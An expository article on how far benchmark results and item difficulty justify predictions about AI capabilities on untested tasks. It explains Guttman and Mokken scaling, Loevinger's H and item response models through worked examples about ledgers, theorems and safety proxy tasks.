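# Inferring untested AI capabilities from benchmark difficulty

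## What is inferred, and from what

Tests of an AI system cover a small part of what people will ask it to do. Evaluators record which test tasks a model passes, then draw conclusions about tasks it was not tested on, such as a harder problem, another problem of the same sort, or a job in an office. People often reason from difficulty, assuming that a system that solves hard problems should solve easy ones and that a system that fails easy problems will fail hard ones. Whether the results of a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them) justify this reasoning depends partly on statistics and partly on what the tests measure.

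Suppose a model has solved several problems in research-level mathematics, and an accountant wants it to add up a 300-line expense ledger. Nobody has tested the model on ledgers. We would hardly doubt that a human mathematician could do this, because people learn to add long before they learn to prove theorems, but language models don't learn in that order. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that models may solve extremely challenging college-level problems and still struggle with some basic arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which reviews evidence published before December 2025, calls this pattern "jagged". Developers fix particular failures from one generation of models to the next, so any list of them soon goes out of date, and the accountant still needs a reason to expect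 this model to add up this ledger correctly.

### Items, difficulty and ability

An item is one scored question or task. A response matrix records the results of many models on many items, with a row for each model and a column for each item. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that most of this matrix is empty because no model takes every benchmark. Inferring a model's result on an untested item means guessing the value of an empty cell. If other models have attempted the item, their results show how hard it is; otherwise, somebody must judge its difficulty from the item itself. Truong and colleagues consider the problem of filling gaps in a partly complete matrix largely solved, but they think prediction for items that no model has attempted is feasible only in restricted domains. However, the gap-filling successes they cite mostly concern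 a model's overall score or rank, which is easier to estimate than its result on one item.

Difficulty is an item's position on a scale from easy to hard, and that position depends on how the scale is defined. Adding up a 300-line ledger is easy if items are ranked by the schooling they require. It ranks higher if they are ordered by human working time, since adding 300 lines by hand may take longer than solving a competition problem. Errors also accumulate. A model that handles each line correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets all 300 lines right only about 74 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues use the term "amalgamation" for this combining of many simple parts, which makes an item harder without requiring better quantitative reasoning.

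Ability is a model's estimated position on the same scale as difficulty. Zhou and colleagues set it at the difficulty where the model has a 50% chance of passing, so a model with ability 4 will fail some items below 4 and pass some above. The chances at higher and lower difficulties come from an item response model, a formula for the probability of passing based on the model's ability and the item's difficulty.

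A model's average score is different from its ability. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8 per cent on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. That figure alone is not enough to estimate the model's chance of solving a particular AIME item, even if the item is known to be very easy or very hard. A model that fails the hardest fifth of a benchmark has the same average as one that fails a random fifth, but only the first model's failures can be predicted from the difficulty of the items.

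All of these numbers measure performance, which is what a model did on some occasion under some conditions. The accountant cares about capability, the underlying property that would explain the result and predict the next one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability from successfully showing it, so a model can fail a test and still have the capability. A child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may fail a test of that understanding because the wording confused her, and a model may fail because of the prompt format or a limit on output length. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that one success does not establish a capability either.

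Psychometrics, the study of mental testing, has names for both errors. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe a family of models in which a "slip" is a wrong answer from a test-taker who has every skill the item needs, and a "guess" is a right answer from one who lacks some of them. Evaluators reduce slips through elicitation, the use of prompting, tools or fine-tuning to get an AI model's best performance. Elicitation does not protect against guesses or against contamination, where the test items appeared in the model's training data and a pass may reflect only memory.

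Jo and Wilson also argue that a benchmark score is already an inference, because treating it as evidence of capability assumes some theory of what capability is. Taking the usual average assumes that errors are random noise, but they write that errors in current AI systems change systematically with phrasing, settings and surrounding context. If so, running the ledger a hundred times with the same prompt measures the model's reliability under that prompt, and the model could give a different answer if the same figures were laid out differently.

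### Five inferences

The accountant makes a hard-to-easy inference, reasoning that because the model passed a harder item, it would pass an easier one. Ordinary users reason the same way whenever they give a model a routine task based on its headline results.

A safety team reasons in the opposite direction, from failure on an easier item to failure on a harder one. If a model fails to find a planted flaw in a short program, the team concludes that the model could not find an unknown flaw in a web browser. Developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute rely on this rule-out inference because testing the harmful task directly may be dangerous or very expensive. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, performance depends so heavily on the particular test examples and prompt that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot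 do something. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

Predicting a model's performance on a new item within the tested range is a more modest inference. Suppose a tutoring company has a model's results on 500 algebra problems, graded from easy to hard by their human pass rates, and wants to know how it would do on problem 501, which is near the middle. The company can estimate the model's chance of success, perhaps seven in ten, from its success rate on problems of similar difficulty rather than from any single result. This only works if the benchmark contains such problems. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution of items over difficulty, which makes gaps in its coverage easier to see. If a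 benchmark has many easy items and many very hard ones but nothing between them, problem 501 falls within its range, but there are no similar items on which to base an estimate.

Forecasters want to know how models would do on items harder than any tested, such as whether a model that passes tasks taking a skilled person up to eight hours would pass one that takes a month. There are no results at that length, so the answer depends on extrapolating a curve. Even within the tested range, difficulty is hard to estimate near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on one common scale, warns that its difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high. Those estimates are also much more uncertain than the rest. When nearly every model fails a benchmark, the results don't show whether it is hard or extremely hard.

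The remaining inference is from one kind of task to another. For example, someone might infer that a model can help a technician whose reaction has gone wrong because it answers written questions about laboratory chemistry as well as a specialist does. A chemist might well consider the technician's problem easier, but solving it takes other abilities, such as interpreting a blurred photograph of the apparatus. The test results fit both "knows chemistry" and "answers written chemistry questions", but only the first generalisation implies that the model could help the technician. A company that buys a model because of its examination scores has chosen between these generalisations, usually without noticing.

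### Why the two directions come apart

Suppose a model either can or cannot pass an item, with no luck involved. Then "if it passes the hard item, it passes the easy one" and "if it fails the easy item, it fails the hard one" are the same claim. Each is the contrapositive of the other, and both rule out only the case where the model passes the hard item but fails the easy one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* traces this reading of "if" to Philo of Megara, for whom a conditional was false only when its first part was true and its second part false. If the rule holds for every pair of items and every model, the items form a cumulative (Guttman) scale.

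Much safety testing relies on proxy tasks, which evaluators test in place of dangerous or costly ones. The argument for using a proxy is that any model that can do the real task can also do the proxy. Evaluators therefore infer that a model that cannot do the proxy cannot do the real task.

Contraposition, the step from "if A then C" to "if not C then not A", can fail when conditionals are probabilistic. The philosopher Ernest Adams, as van Rooij and Mirabile (2021) recount, held that the assertability of "if A then C" depends on the probability of C given A, and that contraposition is then unacceptable even for everyday conditionals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists contraposition among the principles that fail in all the main conditional logics it surveys, including the one that matches Adams's probabilistic account.

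The arithmetic is short. Let *v* be the share of models that pass the hard item and fail the easy one. Then:

P(passes easy, given passes hard) = 1 − *v* / P(passes hard)

P(fails hard, given fails easy) = 1 − *v* / P(fails easy)

When *v* is zero, both probabilities equal 1 (provided some models pass the hard item and some fail the easy one), as in the all-or-nothing case. Otherwise, the same exceptions make up a different share of each group, because the two groups differ in size. The invented figures below describe two sets of 100 models that take the same two items.

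| | Stronger models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both items | 47 | 7 |
| Pass only the easy item | 48 | 33 |
| Pass only the hard item | 3 | 3 |
| Fail both items | 2 | 57 |
| Hard-to-easy inference correct | 47 of 50 (94%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Rule-out inference correct | 2 of 5 (40%) | 57 of 60 (95%) |

Each set contains three exceptions. Among the stronger models, the hard-to-easy inference looks excellent, but the rule-out inference is wrong more often than right. Nearly all of these models can do the easy item, so a failure on it is quite likely a slip. Among the weaker models, the rule-out inference works well, but a pass on the hard item may be a lucky guess. An evaluator who has established 94 per cent in one direction therefore cannot assume that the figure applies in the other. That mistake would be most serious for a proxy task given to a strong model.

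Even the 94 per cent overstates how much a pass on the hard item helps predict a pass on the easy one. Of the stronger models, 95 in 100 pass the easy item anyway, so learning that a model passed the hard one adds nothing. Among the weaker models, a pass on the hard item raises the chance of a pass on the easy one from 40 to 70 per cent. That prediction is less reliable, but the hard-item result improves it.

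The counts in the table are numbers of models. One could instead give a single model repeated attempts or many pairs of items and count the results, and the rates may differ. Our accountant is concerned with one model, so a rate taken over a hundred others helps her only to the extent that hers resembles them.

### What any such inference needs

All five inferences need a ranking of items by difficulty, evidence that the ranking holds for the model being assessed, and a reason to put the untested item on the same scale as the tested ones.

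An evaluator has to rank items by difficulty using something other than the result the ranking is meant to predict. If an item counts as hard because this model failed it, the claim that the model fails hard items is true by definition. Human working time, expert ratings and the pass rates of other models all avoid this circularity, but they can rank the same items differently, as the ledger showed.

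A difficulty order that holds for people, or for last year's models, may not hold for the model being assessed. Psychometricians use the term differential item functioning when test-takers of equal ability from different groups have systematically different chances of passing an item. Truong and colleagues expect this to matter more for AI than for human examinees, because differences in architecture, training data and optimisation may each make an item easier for one family of models than for another. The remedy is to check how often the model itself has failed easier items after passing harder ones. The accountant would learn more from testing the model on twenty short ledgers than from giving it another theorem to prove.

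The case for a common scale is strongest when the easier task is part of the harder one. Jo and Wilson give the item 3 + 4 − 1, which requires addition and subtraction. If a model reliably answers such items by using both skills, it has shown that it can add. But a model can often reach the same answer in more than one way, and then a pass does not show which skill it used. The harder task may also not include the easier one, as when a research proof contains no long addition.

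If two tasks don't share a skill, there may be no single scale of difficulty on which to compare them. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose four separate abilities are rated (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item that demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict failure, because the item demands 4 of the second ability and the model has only 2. By the same rule, the model will probably pass an item that demands (0, 1, 3, 1), because each of its abilities exceeds the matching demand. Neither item is simply easier than the other, since the first requires more of the second ability and the other requires more of the third. If theorems and ledgers are related in this way, success with the theorem is no evidence about the ledger, even if a schoolteacher would rank the ledger as far easier.

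## Cumulative scales and the tests for them

When a schoolteacher ranks keeping a ledger as easier than proving a theorem, the ranking describes how hard the tasks are for people. An evaluator can check whether it also holds for language models if enough models have attempted both tasks. The evaluator counts the models that passed the harder task but failed the easier one, and judges whether they are few enough to treat the two tasks as points on one scale. Social scientists developed the methods for this between the 1940s and the 1970s, mostly for attitude surveys and school tests.

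### Guttman's scale

Louis Guttman, a sociologist who worked on survey answers, proposed the cumulative scale in the 1940s. A survey might ask whether respondents would accept immigrants in their country, in their town and next door. Anyone who would accept them next door should also accept them in the town and the country. *MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (He, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2015) gives an arithmetic version with five items: counting, addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. On a perfect scale, a pupil who can divide can also do the other four.

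The total score on a perfect cumulative scale shows which items were answered correctly. A pupil who scores 3 can count, add and subtract, but cannot multiply or divide. Four right-or-wrong items allow 16 patterns of results, and only five of those fit a given order of difficulty. A benchmark's average score normally doesn't show which items a model failed, but it would if the items formed a perfect cumulative scale.

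Real results contain exceptions, which are counted as errors. Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility is 1 minus the proportion of responses that are errors. An error is a response that differs from the perfect pattern with the same total as its row of the response matrix. For example, a model that passes only the hardest of four items has a total of 1. The perfect pattern for that total is a single pass on the easiest item, so the row contains two errors, one on the easiest item and one on the hardest. A set of items counts as a scale if its reproducibility is at least 0.90, a convention that He and colleagues trace to Guttman.

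A benchmark can clear the 0.90 threshold for reproducibility merely by being very easy or very hard. Suppose that 95 per cent of models pass each of four unrelated items. Reproducibility would still average about 0.93, because nearly every model passes nearly every item and few errors are possible.

A reproducibility above 0.90 also doesn't guarantee that a scale will hold on new data. He and colleagues wrote software that picks out discussion topics from the forums of three online courses and treats each topic as an item, which a student "passes" by posting on it. A standard method of finding topics gave a reproducibility of 0.60, and theirs gave nearly 1.0. But they had designed their method to push the topics towards an ideal scale based on the students' grades, so a high figure for those same students was expected. They remark that validation in psychometrics typically ends once the coefficient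 exceeds 0.90 on the data used to build the scale. Someone who wants to predict an untested result needs the order to hold in results that weren't used to choose it.

### Errors compared with chance

The psychologist Jane Loevinger dealt with the problem of easy thresholds in the late 1940s by comparing errors with chance. Her method looks at items two at a time. A Guttman error occurs whenever a model passes the harder item of a pair and fails the easier one. The scalability coefficient H is

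H = 1 − (observed errors / errors expected by chance)

For each pair of items, the number of errors expected if the items were unrelated is the number of models, times the share that fail the easier item, times the share that pass the harder one. H is 1 when there are no errors, 0 when there are as many as expected, and negative when there are more.

The political scientist Rob Mokken based a practical scaling method on H in 1971. By his rule of thumb, items with an H below 0.30 do not form a usable scale. Values from 0.30 to 0.40 indicate a weak scale, from 0.40 to 0.50 a medium one, and 0.50 or above a strong one. Researchers still apply the 0.30 minimum to individual items. For example, *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), a study of a questionnaire about people's reliance on language models, uses this minimum and reports item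 coefficients between 0.42 and 0.64.

For a single pair of items, a little algebra turns H into a statement about the hard-to-easy inference:

H = [P(passes easy, given passes hard) − P(passes easy)] / [1 − P(passes easy)]

The numerator is how much passing the hard item raises the chance of passing the easy one, and the denominator is the most it could have raised it. Among the weaker models in the previous section's table, passing the hard item raised that chance by 30 points out of a possible 60, so H is 0.50. The rule-out inference gives the same value, because failing the easy item raised the chance of failing the hard one from 90 to 95 per cent, which is half of the possible 10 points.

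Among the stronger models, 94 per cent of those that passed the hard item also passed the easy one, just below the group's overall pass rate of 95 per cent on the easy item. H is therefore −0.20. H measures how much one result adds to the information in the pass rates, so an evaluator who wants to know how often the prediction will be right needs the conditional probability.

### A strong scale with a misleading top item

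Suppose ten models answer four items, labeled A to D from easiest to hardest. In the table, 1 is a pass and 0 is a fail.

| Results on A, B, C, D | Number of models | Guttman errors per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1000 | 2 | 0 |
| 1100 | 2 | 0 |
| 1110 | 3 | 0 |
| 1111 | 1 | 0 |
| 0001 | 1 | 3 |

Eight models pass A, six pass B, four pass C and two pass D, so the pass rates match the order. All the errors come from the model that passes only D, which produces one error in each pair that includes D.

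| Pair | Models failing the easier item | Models passing the harder item | Expected errors | Observed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| A and C | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A and D | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| B and C | 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| B and D | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C and D | 6 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Total | | | 6.0 | 3 |

H is therefore 1 − 3/6 = 0.50, which indicates a strong scale by Mokken's rule of thumb. The odd row contains the only two errors in the 40 responses, so reproducibility is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. Unrelated items with the same pass rates would average about 0.80, so 0.95 is also well above chance.

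Only two models passed D, and one of them failed everything easier than D. Inferring from a pass on D that a model could also do A would therefore be right half the time. Eight of the ten models passed A, so ignoring D and guessing that every model passed A would be right more often.

The overall H of 0.50 combines three items in perfect order with a fourth, D, that fits worse than chance. An item's own coefficient uses only the pairs that include it. D's pairs have 3 observed errors against 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.4 expected by chance, so its coefficient is 1 − 3/2.4 = −0.25. A has a coefficient of 0.58, and B and C each have 0.72. Without D, the remaining three items form a perfect cumulative scale with an H of 1.

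This result could mean that the odd model guessed, that D leaked into its training data, that the answer key is wrong, or that D requires an ability that A, B and C do not. The coefficient cannot distinguish between these explanations, but testing the odd model on several new items of the same kind as D would rule out a single lucky guess and a leaked item.

This trouble is most likely at the top of a scale. Few models pass the hardest items, so one lucky pass is a large share of all the passes on them, and the hard-to-easy inference starts from those passes.

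### Mokken's two models

Guttman's scale does not allow for luck. *TopicResponse* (2016), which revisits the problem of measuring students from forum posts, calls this deterministic model overly idealised and impractical. Mokken replaced its all-or-nothing rule with probabilities, in two versions, one stricter than the other.

The weaker version, the monotone homogeneity model, assumes that all the items depend on one ability, that the chance of passing an item never falls as ability rises, and that the results are locally independent. Local independence means that among models of the same ability, passing one item makes passing another neither more nor less likely. The chance of passing can rise with ability at any rate, including in a sudden jump. *Smoothness-constrained model for nonparametric item response theory* (2017) applies the second assumption by sorting test-takers into ability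 classes and requiring only that the pass rate for each item increases from one class to the next.

If these assumptions hold, two items cannot be negatively correlated across the population of models. The −0.25 for item D would then have to be due to chance in a sample of only ten models. In a large sample, a clearly negative coefficient would show that at least one of the assumptions is false for that item.

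Monotone homogeneity still does not justify the accountant's reasoning. Suppose half of all models never prove the theorem and add up 30 per cent of ledgers correctly, while the other half always prove it and add up 80 per cent correctly. The chance of success on each task rises with ability, as monotone homogeneity requires. Ledgers count as easier because 55 per cent of all attempts at them succeed, against 50 per cent for the theorem. H is 0.56, which indicates a strong scale. But the accountant is choosing among the stronger half, and all of those models are worse at ledgers than at the theorem. Proving the theorem shows that a model belongs to the stronger half, which improves the prediction, though it does not show that the model will do at least as well on the ledger.

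The problem is that the curves cross. On a plot of the chance of success against ability, the theorem's curve starts below the ledger's and ends above it. Mokken's stronger version, double monotonicity, rules this out. For right-or-wrong items, it adds invariant item ordering, which *A One-Parameter Diagnostic Classification Model with Familiar Measurement Properties* (2023) defines as the condition that every test-taker's chances of success put the items in the same order. The paper also shows that this condition can fail in a widely used family of models that sort test-takers by whether they have mastered a skill. In these models, one item can be harder than another for people who lack the skill but easier for people who have it.

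With invariant item ordering, every model's chance of passing an easier item is at least as high as its chance of passing a harder one. If a model proves 90 per cent of theorems of a certain kind, it must get at least 90 per cent of the easier ledgers right. The ordering also guarantees the rule-out inference, since a model that passes an easier item only 5 per cent of the time can pass a harder one at most 5 per cent of the time. Monotone homogeneity alone does not guarantee any minimum success rate on easier items, even when a model's success rate on harder ones is high.

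The guarantee applies to success rates, which a single result does not establish. A model with a 60 per cent chance of passing the hard item and a 70 per cent chance of passing the easy one fits the ordering, but it will still pass the hard item and fail the easy one in 18 per cent of paired attempts.

To test for invariant item ordering, an analyst groups the models by their scores on the other items and compares the pass rates for two items, A and B, within each group. If A is easier than B among weak models but harder among strong ones, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance, the ordering is not invariant. This test needs a large sample. Simulations of Mokken scaling with human-style data suggest 250 to 500 test-takers when the items are good and more than 1,000 when they are poor. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025)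 reports that benchmarks often have results for fewer than 100 models. Many of those models share training data and architecture, so the effective sample is even smaller.

### What a high H can hide

H depends on which models are in the sample as well as on the items. Suppose every middling model has a 60 per cent chance of passing one item and a 40 per cent chance of passing another, independently of each other. In a sample of only middling models, H is 0. Adding an equal number of models that always fail both items, and an equal number that always pass both, changes the pass rates to 53 and 47 per cent. By chance, about 22 per cent of models in this larger sample would make an error, passing the harder item and failing the easier one. Only about 5 per cent do, so H rises to 0.76, even though the items are the same and middling models still make this error 16 per cent of the time.

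Wide samples are common because they help with other tasks, such as estimating how hard the items are. For most of its benchmarks, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* uses twelve models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, chosen to cover a broad span of capability. But an H from such a sample would mostly reflect large recent models beating small old ones. A company choosing between three leading models needs to know whether the items keep their order among models of nearly equal strength, where H is likely to be much lower.

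H also describes a population of models. In the ten-model example, nine models follow the order perfectly and the tenth violates it as badly as a model with one pass can. The H of 0.50 describes the ten as a group but none of them individually. Psychometricians therefore also examine person fit, which means counting the errors in a single model's row and comparing them with the most that a row with the same number of passes could contain. The tenth model has three errors out of a possible three, which could easily be luck with only four items. With several hundred items, the count would show whether this model follows the same order as the others.

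### Screening items, and the case for one dominant ability

Most work that applies these methods to AI benchmarks aims instead to find broken items. If scores on nearly all items rise and fall together across models, an item whose scores don't follow the pattern is suspect. Truong, Tu and colleagues look for such items using a coefficient related to Loevinger's and two kinds of correlation. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) proposes a new measure for this purpose, the signed isotonic R².

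Their measure also compares items in pairs. For items *i* and *j*, it finds the non-decreasing function of the results on *i* that best predicts the results on *j*, and takes the share of the variation in *j* that this function explains. The share gets a minus sign if the two items tend to move in opposite directions, as they would if one had a reversed answer key. An item's score is the average of these signed shares over all the other items, and reviewers start with the lowest-scoring items.

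Hardy and colleagues tested the measure on five datasets in which experts had identified bad items. Three came from AI benchmarks: high-school mathematics, the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, and five subjects from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. The other two came from a 31-item test taken by 7,780 people and a 20-item school science pilot taken by 106 people. They scored the measure by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so blind guessing would score 0.50.

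| Measure | High-school maths | GSM8K | MMLU, five subjects | Human tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.983 |
| Ordinary correlation between items | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.917 |
| Discrimination in an item response model | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.917 |

The new measure always performs close to the best statistic, and it beats ordinary correlation most clearly on the human tests, which contained very few bad items. In repeated trials with samples of 50 models and 200 items, it ranked about 13th on average among more than 100 statistics, while Loevinger's item coefficient ranked about 35th. It is quick to compute and does not require fitting an item response model.

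None of this tests whether items form a cumulative scale. For right-or-wrong items, the signed isotonic R² reduces to the square of the ordinary correlation, with the correlation's sign kept. Two items of very different difficulty cannot correlate strongly, even when they are in perfect order. If 80 per cent of models pass A, 20 per cent pass D, and every model that passes D also passes A, then H is 1 but the squared correlation is only 0.06. In the ten-model example, the new measure would correctly rank D as the most suspicious item, but an evaluator could learn very little from it about whether success on D implies success on A.

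Hardy and colleagues also give a reason to expect a one-ability scale to fit language models better than people. All current language models are first trained to predict text from the internet. The researchers hypothesise that this shared objective is the main influence on performance across many benchmarks, even after later training to follow instructions and match human preferences. If so, a single ability might describe the models adequately, or at least outweigh the others.

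They support this with the MMLU result, where the method works well although the items cover five subjects. That is weak evidence for a single ability. Truong, Tu and colleagues show that items also correlate positively when there are several abilities, as long as those abilities tend to rise together and none of them makes an item harder. Models tend to get better at both chemistry and foreign policy as they get bigger and train more, which would produce the same positive correlations. Hardy and colleagues warn that their method may flag too many items when a test covers strongly distinct abilities. Even one dominant ability would not be enough in the accountant example, where theorems and ledgers changed places in order of difficulty although there was only one ability.

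### Item order on language-model benchmarks

Very few values of H have been published for language-model benchmarks, and very few formal tests of invariant item ordering. Hardy and colleagues compute Loevinger's coefficient for individual items, but they report only how well it finds bad ones and give no H for any benchmark. This gap is odd because anyone who treats a benchmark's total score as a full summary of ability already assumes that the items have the same order of difficulty at every ability level. Truong, Tu and colleagues set out the proof that if the total contains all the information in the results about a model's ability, the results must follow the Rasch model, an item response model whose curves never cross.

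The closest thing to a published test is the item inversion rate in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. This is the share of item pairs, counted for every model, in which the model did worse on the easier item, meaning the one with the higher overall success rate. Across 25 benchmarks, the rate runs from 0.06 for a set of programming-contest problems to 0.29 for logic puzzles about the order of five objects. It is 0.25 for GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions. All 25 rates are below the study's cut-off of 0.30.

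These figures are hard to interpret because they lack Loevinger's correction for chance. The ten-model example has 3 errors in 60 comparisons, a rate of 0.05. That is lower than the rate for any of the 25 benchmarks, but unrelated items with the same pass rates would average only 0.10. On the four benchmarks of agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, each model had one attempt per item. Completely unrelated items would then average at most 0.25, so a cut-off of 0.30 excludes almost nothing. On other benchmarks, the rate may make items look less cumulative than they are, because when a model has four attempts at each of two items of nearly equal difficulty, luck will often reverse their order.

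The same study removed each of its twelve models in turn and re-estimated the difficulties. On every benchmark, the new and old estimates correlated at 0.97 or more on average, so the average order barely depends on any one model. This does not show whether the removed model follows that order, which is what invariant item ordering concerns. In a statistical comparison, curves that never cross also scored better than a more flexible alternative on 21 of the 25 benchmarks. With so few models, however, this comparison has little power to detect crossing, and it penalises the flexible version for its extra parameters.

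A much larger dataset gives reasons for doubt. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two models with 70 billion parameters differ by only seven correct answers in total, yet one is better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. Two variants of a smaller model differ by four correct answers on 250 items about humorous changes to names, but one scores about 30 percentage points higher than the other when the correct option is A and about 35 points lower when it is C.

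If the items measured only one ability, the more able of two models should do at least as well on every item, so reversals like these are evidence against monotone homogeneity itself. They do not strictly prove that the items change order, but the A items and the C items could have the same order for both variants only if one variant scored at least 65 points higher on one group than on the other. Luo and colleagues chose these pairs as illustrations, so the pairs do not show how common such reversals are.

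To look for a general pattern, they fitted a statistical model that places every language model and every item on a map. The closer an item is to a language model, the more likely that model is to answer it correctly, after allowing for the model's overall strength and the item's overall difficulty. The order of difficulty can therefore differ from one language model to another. Items often sit near others that share the same correct answer. In a task about following directions, the 145 items whose answer is "No" form one cluster and the 105 whose answer is "Yes" form another. Evidently, some language models do better when the answer is "Yes" and others when it is "No", regardless of the directions.

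Part of this comes from the scoring. In a separate trial with 18 models and four benchmarks, items grouped more strongly by correct answer when the scorer compared the probabilities of the option labels, such as A or B, than when it compared the full text of the options. Scoring the full text may therefore give a more consistent order among the same items.

A question's difficulty can also change with its language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of the same questions in several languages. For MGSM, a set of translated school mathematics questions, agreement between the difficulty orders was 0.544, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no agreement. Errors in estimating the difficulties probably lower that figure, and translation may make some questions harder. Even so, a difficulty ranking based on English results may not hold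 in Swahili.

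## What item response models predict about untested items

An item response model gives the probability that a language model will pass an item, even if that pairing has never been tested. Knowing only which items are easier than others is not enough to work out this probability. Analysts make the predictions by fitting a curve to existing results, using assumptions that language models may not meet.

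### Three formulas

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of these formulas in 1960:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and exp means the number e (about 2.72) raised to the power in brackets. Analysts estimate θ and b together from the response matrix, so difficulty here reflects the pass rates of the models in the sample. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two numbers.

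| Ability minus difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

In an item response model, "can do" is therefore a probability. A model whose ability is two units above an item's difficulty still fails the item 12 per cent of the time, and its ability must be 4.6 units above to pass 99 per cent of the time. If the accountant's model is two units above the difficulty of her ledgers, she should expect about one total in eight to be wrong.

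The failure rate of one in eight could mean that the model fails an eighth of its attempts at any given ledger, or that it always fails on one ledger in eight and always gets the rest right. Many benchmarks record only one attempt per item, so their data cannot distinguish the two cases. The difference matters to the accountant because running a ledger again helps only in the first case.

The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

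P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

An item with a high a has a steep curve, so it separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. When a is low, the chance of passing rises slowly over a wide range of abilities. In the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter or 1PL model, every a equals 1. Estimates of a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can finish, use a curve from the same family, with a single ability for each model and difficulty measured by how long the task takes humans.

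On a multiple-choice test, even a hopeless model gets some answers right. The three-parameter logistic model (3PL) therefore adds a floor, c:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For a question with four options, the guessing parameter c is about 0.25. An AI model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes 62.5 per cent of the time, because it would otherwise fail half the time and guesses correctly in a quarter of those cases.

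Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so analysts fix the zero point by convention, often at the average ability. Some also multiply the gap between ability and difficulty by a constant. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) uses 1.702. On that scale, a model two units above an item with a discrimination of 1 fails it only 3 per cent of the time. A two-unit gap may therefore be much larger in one publication than in another.

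### What one hard success is worth

Suppose half of all models have ability 0 and half have ability 3, and an evaluator doesn't know which kind she has. Her model passes an item of difficulty 3, and she wants to predict its result on an item of difficulty 0. Under Rasch's formula, the first pass raises the probability that the model will pass the easier item from about 73% to about 91%.

| | Ability 0 | Ability 3 | All models |
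|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the hard item | 5% | 50% | 27% |
| Share of the models that pass it | 9% | 91% | 100% |
| Chance of passing the easy item | 50% | 95% | 73% |

Before the test, her best prediction for the easy item was 73 per cent, the average of 50 and 95. After the pass, there is a 91 per cent chance that she has one of the more capable models. Weighting 50 by 9 per cent and 95 by 91 per cent raises her prediction for the easy item to 91 per cent.

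If both items have four options and the guessing parameter c is 0.25, a pass on the hard item is weaker evidence of high ability. Models of ability 0 pass it 29 per cent of the time, mostly by guessing, and models of ability 3 pass it 62.5 per cent of the time. A model that passes therefore has a 69 per cent chance of being one of ability 3, and its predicted chance of passing the easy item rises only from 79 to 86 per cent.

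Guessing weakens the evidence from failures less than the evidence from successes. A model that fails a multiple-choice item did not know the answer and also guessed wrong. The chance of guessing wrong is three-quarters for both weaker and stronger models, so it cancels out when comparing them. A model that fails the easy item therefore has a 91 per cent chance of being one of the weaker ones, with or without guessing. Guessing still makes it less certain that a model that fails the easy item will also fail the hard one, because a weak model may guess the hard item correctly. Without guessing, failing the easy item raises the chance of failing the hard one from 73 to 91 per cent, while with guessing it rises from 54 to 69 per cent.

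Slips, where a capable model gets an easy item wrong, make failures less informative. A four-parameter version of the formula allows for them by setting a ceiling below 1 on the chance of success, even for the ablest models. With a ceiling of 0.95 and no guessing, a pass on the hard item is exactly as informative as before, but the chance that a model failing the easy item is one of the weaker ones falls from 91 to 85 per cent. Guessing is therefore the main concern when an evaluator infers from a pass on a hard item that a model can do easier ones, and slips are the main concern when an evaluator infers from a failure on an easy item that it can't do harder ones.

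It is hard to tell from real data whether these extra parameters are needed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formulas to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a pass. It compared the fits using two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. By the more lenient measure, a guessing parameter was worth adding on one benchmark and a slip parameter on none. By the stricter measure, no formula with more parameters than the 2PL was worth using on any benchmark.

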